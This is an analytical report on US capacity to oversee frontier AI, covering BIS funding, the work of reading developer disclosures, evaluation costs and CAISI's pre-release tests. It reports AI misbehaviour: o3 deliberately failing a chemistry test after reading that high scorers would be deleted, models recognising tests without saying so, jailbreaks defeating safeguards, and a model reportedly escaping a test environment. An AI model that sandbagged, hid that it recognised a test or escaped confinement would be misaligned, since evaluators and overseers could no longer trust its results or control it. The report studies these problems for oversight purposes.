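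That was $32 million less than BIS had requested, and it included none of the increase for the AI order. If the agency's costs rose as it had forecast, it also had to find about $18 million in savings to continue its existing work. It could still have moved staff to the AI reports, but only by taking them from licensing, tariffs or enforcement, which were also short of people.

The request came too late to help anyway. If Congress had approved all of it by 1 October 2024, and hiring had taken the three months that BIS allowed, the analysts would have started around New Year, about three weeks before Trump revoked the order.

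### After the order

BIS's budget then grew quickly, for other reasons. For fiscal 2026 the Trump administration requested $303 million and 830 positions, which it called the largest increase in the bureau's history. Of the extra $112 million, $106 million and 226 positions were for enforcement. The other $6 million was for 19 positions, to add engineers who specialise in controlling sensitive technologies. None of the increase was for AI reports, since the order was no longer in force.

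There was a good case for more enforcement. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, each of its enforcement officers was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, far more than officers at comparable agencies. The House Appropriations Committee backed the full $303 million in *House Report 119-272*. Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025) reported that the Senate committee had approved only $211 million. The two chambers settled on $235 million, in a law that Trump signed on 23 January 2026.

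Most of the new money went to enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, put its 2026 enforcement budget at $122 million in testimony to a House committee that July. The enforcement budget was $86 million in 2024, so enforcement took about $36 million of the $44 million increase. Everything else that BIS does, including licensing, tariff investigations and industry surveys, had about $8 million more than in 2024, a rise of less than 8 percent.

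Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the committee that even the enforcement staff were "spread too thin" and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". He was there to ask for money, but BIS also had results to show. It had imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and its agents had helped bring charges over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers with advanced chips through Southeast Asia.

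The administration wants to nearly double BIS's budget again in fiscal 2027, to $450 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026). Enforcement would grow from 299 positions to 669. The House bill would provide the full amount, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary*, but Congress has not passed a final bill. Until it does, BIS is presumably operating on roughly its 2026 budget, under the same stopgap as NIST.

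| Fiscal year | BIS's request | What Congress provided | Technical and analytical posts in the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Not covered here | $191M | Not covered here |
| 2025 | $223.4M | $191M | 3 analysts for AI developer and cluster reports |
| 2026 | $303M | $235M | 19, for engineers on sensitive technologies |
| 2027 | $450M | Undecided | 38, for engineers and technical experts |

The 2027 request includes 38 technical posts, which would cost $11.7 million. There were only three analysts in 2025, but the new posts are for a different job. The engineers would decide whether exports need a licence and appear as technical witnesses in criminal cases, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary of the request by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

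Some of that knowledge would carry over to AI reports. An engineer who can tell whether a chip exceeds a performance limit could also check a company's claim about the computing power of its cluster, but probably wouldn't know how to interpret a red-team test on biological weapons.

The supply-chain programme, which was meant to process the cloud reports, would get no increase in 2027. Kessler told the committee that the office was concentrating on a rule that keeps technology from China and other adversaries out of American cars, and that he expected its workload to stay steady.

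### Chips in late 2026

BIS has since taken on more work on chips. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule that adds export controls on advanced chips and on some foreign data centres that provide remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule was the government's first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026).

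The new rule covers a similar subject to the cloud reports in Biden's order, but it deals with data centres abroad and works through export controls instead of reports. In both cases, BIS staff have to work out who is really using a distant computer and what for, which is harder than checking where a shipment of chips has gone.

Enforcement seems to be crowding out other work. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, finds that the department is emphasizing export control enforcement and engaging less with industry. To get useful reports from AI developers, an agency would need to talk to them a lot, if only to agree on what the questions meant.

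Money may not be the main obstacle even for enforcement. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), some former officials describe "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and allege that the department failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling. These former officials may have grievances. But if they are right, the department had the evidence and the legal power to act on it, and failed to do so in the part of BIS that Congress had funded best.

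## What does it take to turn a company's disclosure into a judgement of risk?

If BIS had hired its three analysts and received the first quarterly reports, someone would have had to store each report safely, check that it was complete and true, interpret the results, repeat or extend the most important tests, and advise an official who could act. These five steps require different skills, and testing costs far more than the rest.

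*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a government body needs before it can use such reports. It must be able to protect secret information, understand what it reads, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to act impartially. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, so the list is partly a developer's view of whom it would trust with its secrets. The paper warns that building these abilities will take governments a lot of time and talent.

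| Step | Skills | Computing and access | Security clearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive and secure the report | Information security, record keeping | A protected system for files; no access to the model | Only if the file contains classified material |
| Check that it is complete and true | Machine-learning engineering, auditing | Little computing; company records, sometimes staff and premises | Rarely |
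| Interpret the results | Model testing, statistics, biology, chemistry, cybersecurity | Little computing; full records of the tests | For nuclear weapons and some other subjects |
| Repeat or extend the tests | The same specialists, plus engineers to run the tests | Large computing bills; the model itself, with and without safeguards | For tests that use classified questions |
| Advise someone who can act | Policy, law, clear writing | None | Often, to compare the findings with intelligence |

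Most of the technical work needs no security clearance. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, a proposal for a new research centre under the Commerce Department, gives one exception. Only someone allowed to see particular secrets can find out whether a model could leak them.

### Storing and checking a report

In the Federal Register, BIS called the data "extremely sensitive" and asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it. A thief with a full report would know how a company guards its model weights. The red-team results might include the prompts that got a model to help with a weapon. Kolt and colleagues suggest sending cyber findings to a cyber agency and biological findings to a biosecurity agency. Each finding would then reach people who understand it, but someone would still have to read the whole report.

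Checking a disclosure is harder, because an analyst can't see what a company left out. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that regulators have no independent way to learn which models a company uses only internally, or what those models can do. With a public model, users may at least notice if it is more capable than its developer claimed.

Some omissions would be honest mistakes. BIS wanted companies to count a multiply-accumulate step, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, as two operations. A company that counted it as one would report a training run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations as 0.8 × 10²⁶, which is below the reporting threshold.

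An analyst could catch some errors with arithmetic. Suppose a company reports a cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, says it was busy for 60 days, and lists no training run above the threshold. At 35 percent of its theoretical speed, the cluster would have done 10²⁰ × 0.35 × 5.2 million seconds, or about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which is enough for a run above the threshold. The company may have a good explanation, such as several smaller runs or a lot of paying customers, and the analyst could ask for it.

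If a company's answer was unsatisfactory, BIS could have used the Defense Production Act to inspect the company's records and premises and take sworn testimony. But its inspectors would have had to understand technical records such as training logs.

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that food labelling, which advocates of AI disclosure often use as a comparison, shows how disclosures can go largely unchecked. Regulators largely gave up testing random samples of food, and Congress's audit agency concluded in 1994 that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend mostly on the food industry.

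The government has also struggled to get complete disclosures from its own agencies. According to Guha and colleagues, a 2020 order told federal agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI, and at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. Customs and Border Protection at first left out its facial scanning system because it did not class the system as AI.

### Reading one red-team finding

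A company might report that its model gives little help with a biological weapon. The claim is plausible, at least for older models. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) cites a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, which suggested that language models of the time might help unskilled attackers no more than the internet alone did. But an analyst needs to know how the company reached its finding before relying on it.

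Judging risk from a company's test results requires knowing how hard the testers tried, because a weak attempt makes any model look safe. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed about 40 times as much effort to get round the safeguards of the more resistant one. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours. A team that stopped after an hour would have passed the more resistant model, although the institute's testers got round the safeguards of every system they tried.

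A model's test results also depend on the software around it. Testers often add a scaffold, which lets the model use tools and break a task into parts. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the success rate on a set of software problems by almost 40 percent, according to the AI Security Institute. That figure doesn't carry over directly to biology, but an analyst should be wary of a biological test that gave the model no tools.

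To judge risk from a company's disclosure, a reader needs to know which version of the model was tested. A developer may test an unfinished model in March, train it further in April, and release it in May with a search tool attached. The March result then describes a different model from the one people use. The search tool could matter because, in the British tests, models with tools could by 2025 find DNA sequences in online databases from only general instructions, although they still struggled to put a complete design together.

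An analyst needs one test result with the model's safeguards on and another with them off. If the safeguards were on, a finding of "little help" may only mean that the model refused. That finding is useful for judging the risk from an ordinary customer who types in a question, but much less useful for judging the risk from someone who steals the weights and retrains the model to stop refusing.

**What was the human baseline?** RAND's comparison group was people with internet access. The British institute compares models with people who hold doctorates, who score only 38 percent on its biology questions. The best models in 2025 scored 60 percent higher than that, or about 61 percent. The two comparisons can give opposite results, because a model may outscore a biologist on written questions and still be of little use to a novice who has never worked in a laboratory.

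The size of the study also matters. If two of 20 novices complete a task using the internet, and four of 20 others complete it using the model, the company could truthfully report no statistically significant difference. But the success rate was twice as high with the model, and a study this small can't show whether that was a real effect or luck.

Kolt and colleagues list much of what a report on biological risks should contain, including the size and skills of the testing team, any fine-tuning or special tools, and the model's advantage over methods without AI. A government could put these items on a form, but Biden's order did not specify them. BIS would have had to write the questions itself, and to do that it would have needed to know the subject already.

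Red-team results are still more useful than most other things a company could report. Guha and colleagues make this point with Galactica, a language model that Meta trained on carefully chosen scientific papers. Galactica produced false and biased text much as other models did, so a description of its training data would have been a poor guide to its behaviour.

Judging a model's risk takes more than a complete set of test results. *The Closing Window* (2026) notes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that researchers have only begun to work out in detail how AI could cause a catastrophe. The analyst also has to determine who might misuse the model, what that person already knows, and which step toward causing harm the model makes easier.

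### Sixty hours a report

At the top of BIS's estimate, 15 companies would each report four times a year, for a total of 60 reports. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year after holidays and leave, two employees would have 60 hours per report. The three analysts that BIS requested would have had 90. If only eight companies had to report, two employees would have had about 112 hours per report.

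The reports would have arrived in batches, though, with at most two months between one set of answers and the next notices. Two people work about 600 hours in that time, or 40 hours for each of 15 reports.

In sixty hours, or seven and a half working days, a competent analyst could read a 200-page report closely, compare it with the previous quarter's, check the computing figures, send follow-up questions and write a short memo. The analyst could also notice that a biological test lacked a baseline. The 83 hours that a company would spend on each report can hardly include the testing it describes, so comparing the two figures may make sixty hours seem more generous than it is.

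Sixty hours is too little to repeat a serious test, and is enough for a careful reading only if the reader knows the subject. Two people can't be experts in all of virology, software flaws, machine learning and data-centre security, so they would depend on outside help for some parts of every report.

Fewer reports would give the analysts more time for each. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asked BIS to require reports only once or twice a year. Two employees would then have had 240 hours for each yearly report or 120 for each twice-yearly one, but with yearly reports a company could train and release a model before BIS heard of it.

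A fairly small amount of money would also have fixed the shortage of reading time. If BIS had spent half of the $4.8 million it requested for outside services on specialists, at IFP's figure of $350,000 each, it would have gained about seven people. Together with the three analysts, they would have had 300 hours per report.

### What independent testing costs

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an unusually clear account of how much work a single evaluation takes. METR is a non-profit that tests AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. It estimates the task length at which an agent fails half the time, measuring length by how long a human expert needs.

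METR's staff first set up access to the model and try it on a few practice tasks, adjusting the scaffold as they go. Then they run it six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all. The runs should in theory take a day, but the software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to review runs in which the agent may have cheated. METR says the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

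Public figures for the staff hours an evaluation takes are hard to find. Assuming three people work full-time for two weeks, one evaluation takes 240 hours, four times what two BIS employees would have had for a whole report. The evaluation also covers only software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR can't keep up with every release either. In May 2026, for example, it had no results for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

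Testers often get a model for less time than their tests take. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that outside testers, including CAISI, lack the time and access to test frontier models rigorously. The problem is worst for the studies that would be most informative about biological weapons, which measure how much a model improves people's performance. Recruiting participants and watching them work takes a long time, so these studies rarely fit into the period before a release.

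The computing cost of testing a model varies a lot. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one research group spent about $40,000, or about $4,400 per model, to run nine models through nine sets of agent tasks once. Repeating every test eight times to get more reliable results would cost about $320,000, or about $36,000 per model. A single run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500.

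| What the money buys | Approximate computing cost |
|---|---|
| One model, nine sets of agent tasks, one run | $4,400 |
| One model, nine sets of agent tasks, eight runs | $36,000 |
| One agent, PaperBench, one run | $9,500 |
| One agent, PaperBench, eight runs | $76,000 |

The choice of model also affects the price. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on long AI research tasks in June and July 2026, reports an average cost per task of $89.90 for Opus 4.7 and $16.50 for GPT-5.5, although the two scored almost the same.

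Repeated runs matter even more when testing for danger, because an attacker may need only one success, whereas a business wants an agent that succeeds every time. If a model completes a dangerous step in 10 percent of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail. Over eight attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. The British AI Security Institute usually repeats each task ten times, which raises the chance to 65 percent.

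Somebody also has to measure how well humans do the same tasks. For this, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of whom attended leading universities. RE-Bench, an earlier METR test of AI research skills, used 71 attempts by experts at tasks of up to eight hours, according to Hugging Face, which adds up to as much as 568 hours of expert time for seven tasks.

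Testers can spread the cost of a baseline over many models, but it doesn't stay useful for long. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* that most of its original tasks had taken people eight hours or less and that it needed longer ones. By May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At an assumed $100 an hour, three successful human attempts at each of 50 sixteen-hour tasks would cost $240,000, not counting failed attempts.

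These figures allow a rough estimate of what testing would cost a government office. Suppose that 15 companies each release two models a year that are worth testing. At 240 hours each, 30 evaluations take 7,200 hours, or four full-time people, who cost $1.4 million at IFP's rate. Computing at $36,000 per model adds $1.1 million, for a total of $2.5 million a year for one area of danger. Biden's order listed four areas for red-team reports, and covering them all at that rate would cost about $10 million, which was the Institute's annual appropriation. The estimate leaves out test design, human baselines and laboratory work.

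This estimate could easily be wrong by half in either direction, since some companies would release nothing and biology would cost more than software. But the Federation of American Scientists reaches a similar scale by a different method. It expects a testing centre to need millions of dollars a year for computing alone, and estimates that even a small prototype, with dozens of researchers and support staff, would cost a few tens of millions.

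Hugging Face argues that safety institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. That seems right for a full programme of repeated tests. An office with $10 million could afford any single test in the table, but would have more trouble finding people to run it. Developers can also lower the bill, as AI companies have done by giving METR access and free computing, but the tester then depends on the goodwill of the company whose claims it is checking.

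### When the model recognises the test

All of these costs rest on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it does elsewhere. O'Brien describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test along with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted answers that earned a failing score.

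The note made the test artificial, and a model can recognise a test without cheating on it. At the end of 2025 the British institute had seen models underperform when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. Testers still have to rule that out. O'Brien reports that in British testing, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Searching the records for such disclosures would therefore miss most cases in which the model recognised a test.

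This makes testing harder. Testers have to build more realistic tasks, which take longer to write and run, and read more of what the model did. If a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each run, reading 100 suspicious runs out of 1,000 takes 25 hours, while reading all 1,000 takes 250. O'Brien also wants testers to have access to a model's internal activity while it works, which might reveal things that don't appear in its answers. Few people have the skills to interpret that activity, and companies closely restrict access to it.

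Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to get worse, because more capable models should be better at hiding that they have recognised a test. Someone reading a company's report therefore also needs to know if the testers behind the "little help" finding checked whether the model was trying.

### Advising someone who can act

The last step needs little equipment, but it does need someone to receive the findings. In Britain, the AI Security Institute works with the national cybersecurity centre and defence scientists, and passes its findings to developers so that they can strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. An American analyst with an alarming report would likewise have to explain it to people in other agencies, in enough detail for them to decide whether to order more tests, warn the company or prepare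 for an attack.

Researchers have doubted from the start that regulators could do this work. Guha and colleagues first made this argument in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *AI Regulatory Alignment* (2023), the month after Biden signed the order. In the longer version, they explain that the agency has to know what to ask for and then spend heavily to verify the answers, even though disclosure looks cheap because the company gathers the information. Drawing on earlier research, they conclude that disclosure works best when the recipient can understand it, act on it and check it.

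Their argument only partly fits Biden's order. By "disclosure" they mean information for the public. They call reports to the government "registration" and treat them separately. Unlike an ordinary consumer, an agency can hire a biologist to read a difficult report. For registration, they worry about the volume of reports, evasion, and coordination between agencies. Volume was a small problem with at most 15 companies, but the other two worries apply.

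They also cite evidence that disclosure can work without much enforcement. When hedge funds had to report more about themselves, they changed their internal governance and their reports became more accurate. But sophisticated investors were reading those reports. Confidential reports from AI developers would have had no readers outside the government, so its analysts would also have had to provide the scrutiny that investors gave the hedge funds.

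Banking offers a less encouraging precedent. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) says that the international Basel II rules required large banks to disclose their internal risk models, but regulators lacked the technical capacity to judge whether the models worked. According to the paper, the consequences became visible in the 2008 financial crisis. The crisis had many other causes, but the comparison is a good one because bank regulators had far more staff and legal power than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to oversee AI.

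*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) asks whether hiring more experts would be enough. It distinguishes people who can discuss a technology credibly with its makers from people who could help build it. Regulators have mostly relied on the first kind of knowledge, which the paper argues starts to become insufficient as systems become more capable. Disclosure can overcome a company's secrecy, but it can't by itself enable the overseer to understand the system. This argument is theoretical and hard to test, but it matches the practical problem of the biological finding, where the most useful reader would be someone who had run such tests.

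*Position* (2024), a paper on technical talent in AI governance, also concludes that governments need more technical experts to write and enforce AI policy. But fewer than one percent of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022, according to figures cited by Guha and colleagues. The Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap that applies to most federal workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times the cap.

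## What did the AI Safety Institute manage to do with what it had?

By the end of 2024, with about $10 million a year and perhaps twenty people, the Institute had published draft guidance on time, gained early access to two leading developers' models, and tested one model from each before its release. It kept testing under the Trump administration, but in June 2026 White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reports on leading models.

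### The order's deadlines

On 22 May 2024 NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told the House science committee that the agency was on track to meet every deadline in Biden's AI order. She also warned, according to Axios, that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more money for the Institute. House Republicans were considering a 6 percent cut to NIST at the time.

In *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, her written testimony in defense of a budget request, Locascio (2024) asked for $50 million to "fully realize" the goals of the order and the Institute. She also said the 2024 cuts had already led NIST to freeze hiring and let go of students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on electric vehicles and on clinical and biological standards. None of those subjects is AI, so NIST may have kept to the order's timetable partly by letting other laboratories absorb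 the cuts.

The main deadline for guidance was 26 July 2024. According to NIST, the Commerce Department released a set of guidance documents and tools that day, including the Institute's first public draft on how developers should evaluate and reduce risks. Developers still had no final version to follow.

Writing guidance suits a small office because outsiders will help for free. In early 2024 the government launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other groups to work with the Institute. One of its tasks was to work on guidance about how the companies involved in building and using an AI system depend on one another. When the consortium started, VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reported that nobody had explained where the Institute's funding would come from.

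The members included companies the guidance was meant for. This is normal at NIST, and it matters less for a voluntary document than for a test of a member's own product.

### Access by agreement

The Institute needed a developer's cooperation to test a model before release, because the order gave it no power to demand one. On 29 August 2024 it announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the Institute would receive access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The Institute and the companies would also research together how to measure and reduce risks, and the Institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

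The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could hold back a model, or offer it for only a few days, without breaking the law. NIST did not announce how long before a release testers would get access, or whether they would get a version without safeguards.

Even so, the agreements improved on what the Institute had before. When Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the British institute tested it and passed the results to the Americans. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the British testers probably had very shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. This is a guess based on what Anthropic left out, but the concern is reasonable because users have far more time than testers and may find dangerous abilities that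 a short test missed.

### The test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, 54 days after NIST announced the agreements. The American and British institutes had each run their own tests before the release, and they published the results on 19 November.

The testers assessed the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they used written questions and agent tasks, had experts watch the model at work, and tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past its safeguards.

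The technical report by the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the procedure. Staff first ran the model on practice tasks and read the results to find problems that limited its performance, such as a badly worded prompt or a broken tool. After fixing those problems, they ran the full set of tasks, reviewed the output and wrote up their findings.

The American testers assessed the model's hacking ability with Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from professional competitions. The model got ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 steps per attempt, and one success counted as a solution. It solved 13 of the 40. The best of the three older models tested for comparison solved 14, a difference well within the margin of error. None of the four models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

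This finding suggests that the new model offered hackers little they couldn't already get from its rivals. It also gives a rough idea of where all the models got stuck.

On multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, the model alone scored well below human experts in most categories, but when the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute did not publish its own biology results.

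Publicly available jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the American tests, and the British testers could also routinely get around them. Both institutes noted that other developers' models had the same weakness.

Neither institute published the number of days it had with the model. NIST wrote only that the tests took place "in a limited time period with finite resources". If the Institute's access began under the August agreement, it had at most 54 days, and probably far fewer. The two institutes also spent much less on running the model than hiring a person for the same tasks would have cost, so a determined user with a bigger budget might have got more out of it.

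US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the results as a sign of whether the model was safe to release, because the two institutes had measured only a few abilities.

### The test of o1

OpenAI released its o1 model on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. This time they covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development, but published nothing on safeguards.

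| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking tasks at apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

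The clearest advance was in the American hacking test, where o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges, including three cryptography challenges that none of the other models had solved. Otherwise it performed about as well as the older models, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

But the institutes were testing an unfinished version of the model that OpenAI's customers never used. It had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers had to build workarounds. These problems may partly explain its poor score in software engineering. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) add that the version they tested lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

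The published figures also contain a mistake. In NIST's summary, o1 scored 36 percent on the British apprentice-level hacking tasks and the best comparison model scored 46 percent, but in the technical report both scored 46 percent. The 36 percent is probably a copying error, because it was Sonnet's score a month earlier.

Even correct figures are hard to compare across the two reports. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57 percent on the machine-learning tasks in November. In December, NIST listed it among the models for comparison with o1, but the best comparison model scored only 49 percent on those tasks. Either the testers left Sonnet out of that test, or its score fell by at least eight points in a month, presumably because they had changed the set-up. A change that large would matter more than most of the differences between models in the table.

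### Ready-made tests

The Institute's lack of money probably shows most clearly in its choice of tests. For Sonnet, it used four existing public test sets, one for each subject, and put real work into repairing and adapting them. The British institute had 47 hacking challenges of its own choosing, 32 of which it had developed privately.

Public tests are cheap, and other researchers can repeat the results. But the questions and answers may have ended up in a model's training data, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization. The British testers checked for this and found that Sonnet did slightly worse on the private challenges than on the public ones, but they had too few challenges to be sure why.

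The British institute has about eight times the American office's budget, according to ABC News. It had also started pre-release tests earlier in the year, so experience may explain some of the difference.

### Did the tests change a release?

Both companies received the findings before they released their models. Nothing public suggests that either one delayed, limited or altered its release in response. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) both mention the joint test, but OpenAI's card omits what the institutes found. The o1 results became public 13 days after the model's release, and the Sonnet results four weeks after.

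Better evidence comes from 2025, when the office had become CAISI. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the company gave both governments several early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a system that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Government testers found a range of weaknesses before and after the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the system.

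The company is describing its own good conduct, but its account is fairly specific, and I see no reason to doubt that the testers found real weaknesses.

A small team can do this kind of work well because the developer wants the flaws fixed and will act without being forced. It is much less clear what the office could do about a problem that a developer preferred to ignore.

In June 2026 the Trump administration interfered with a release far more directly when it forced Anthropic to disable its newest and most powerful models over what the company called unspecified national security concerns, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. No public evidence connects that order to CAISI's tests, but the order shows that the administration could stop a model despite the limits of CAISI's own powers.

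### Borrowed experts

The Institute stretched its budget by borrowing people from richer agencies. On 20 November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which it chaired. The first members were the Departments of Defense, Energy (including ten of its national laboratories) and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. Each member was to lend experts, technical facilities and other resources, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

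In the o1 test, for example, hacking specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read records of the model's attempts and commented on how realistic the challenges were and how the model might do in a real attack. Experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

An office of twenty could not have employed all of these people, and some of them probably knew classified material that a test of weapons knowledge would need. So the $10 million understates what went into the tests, though the agencies have not published how much time they gave. Because their experts had other jobs, the Institute could not count on having their help the week a developer offered a model.

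### The chemistry benchmark

In February 2025, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, also announced a research agreement with the Institute to develop evaluations together. The first result, a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, came out twenty months later, on 28 October 2026.

DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds. Earlier chemistry tests mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas these questions could come from an honest chemist or somebody planning an attack. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half of the questions correctly, with the best reaching about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose. The researchers expected models to refuse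 more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale keeps the questions private, so DualChem avoids the main weakness of the public tests that the Institute used in 2024. The government chose chemistry as the subject. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government should analyse the results and make any decisions. He also said that Scale could easily build similar tests in other fields, though he has an obvious interest in selling them.

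### Depending on the companies

Scale's role is one example of a wider problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests by developers or by assessors they choose. That is an overstatement, because developers didn't choose CAISI's staff or pay their salaries. But they did decide whether CAISI got a model early, which version it got and how long it had access.

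A testing office that relies on developers for access to their models has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A tester who publishes an embarrassing result may worry about getting the next model late. No public evidence shows that the Institute softened a finding for this reason, and it did publish the failures of Sonnet's safeguards.

Some of the companies also want a stronger office. ABC News reported that by August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the office more money and support. Developers also supported the office by giving it free access to their models, though neither the office nor the developers have published what that access was worth or whether companies also donated computing.

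### Chinese models

CAISI could download and run Chinese models whose weights were public, so it did not need anyone's permission to test them. It published several such evaluations. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) cites CAISI's 1 May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and its work on security flaws in DeepSeek's open models.

In July 2026 CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development or offensive cyber operations", according to a letter by Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California. He adds that the model escaped from a testing environment in August.

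Testers can study a downloaded model for as long as they like and remove its safeguards themselves. However, the model has already been released by then, so they can warn its users about what they find but cannot make the release safer.

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, reported on 6 May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the US government early access to unreleased models. That brought the number of leading American developers with such arrangements to five, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

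### The halt to publication

A month later, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, DIGITIMES, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models could do. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction.

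It followed an executive order of 2 June 2026, which called for a new framework for testing frontier models. Developers could choose to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release; the limit in an earlier draft was reportedly 90 days. Thirty days would be enough for an evaluation like METR's, but probably not for a study of whether a model helps novices with laboratory work. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order assigned work to a new group that CAISI was already doing.

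Members of both parties objected. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, about the reported halt. He argued that the ability to evaluate frontier AI would only become more important as more industries adopted it (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Khanna wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August with a narrower complaint, that CAISI had stopped publishing what it found about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026).

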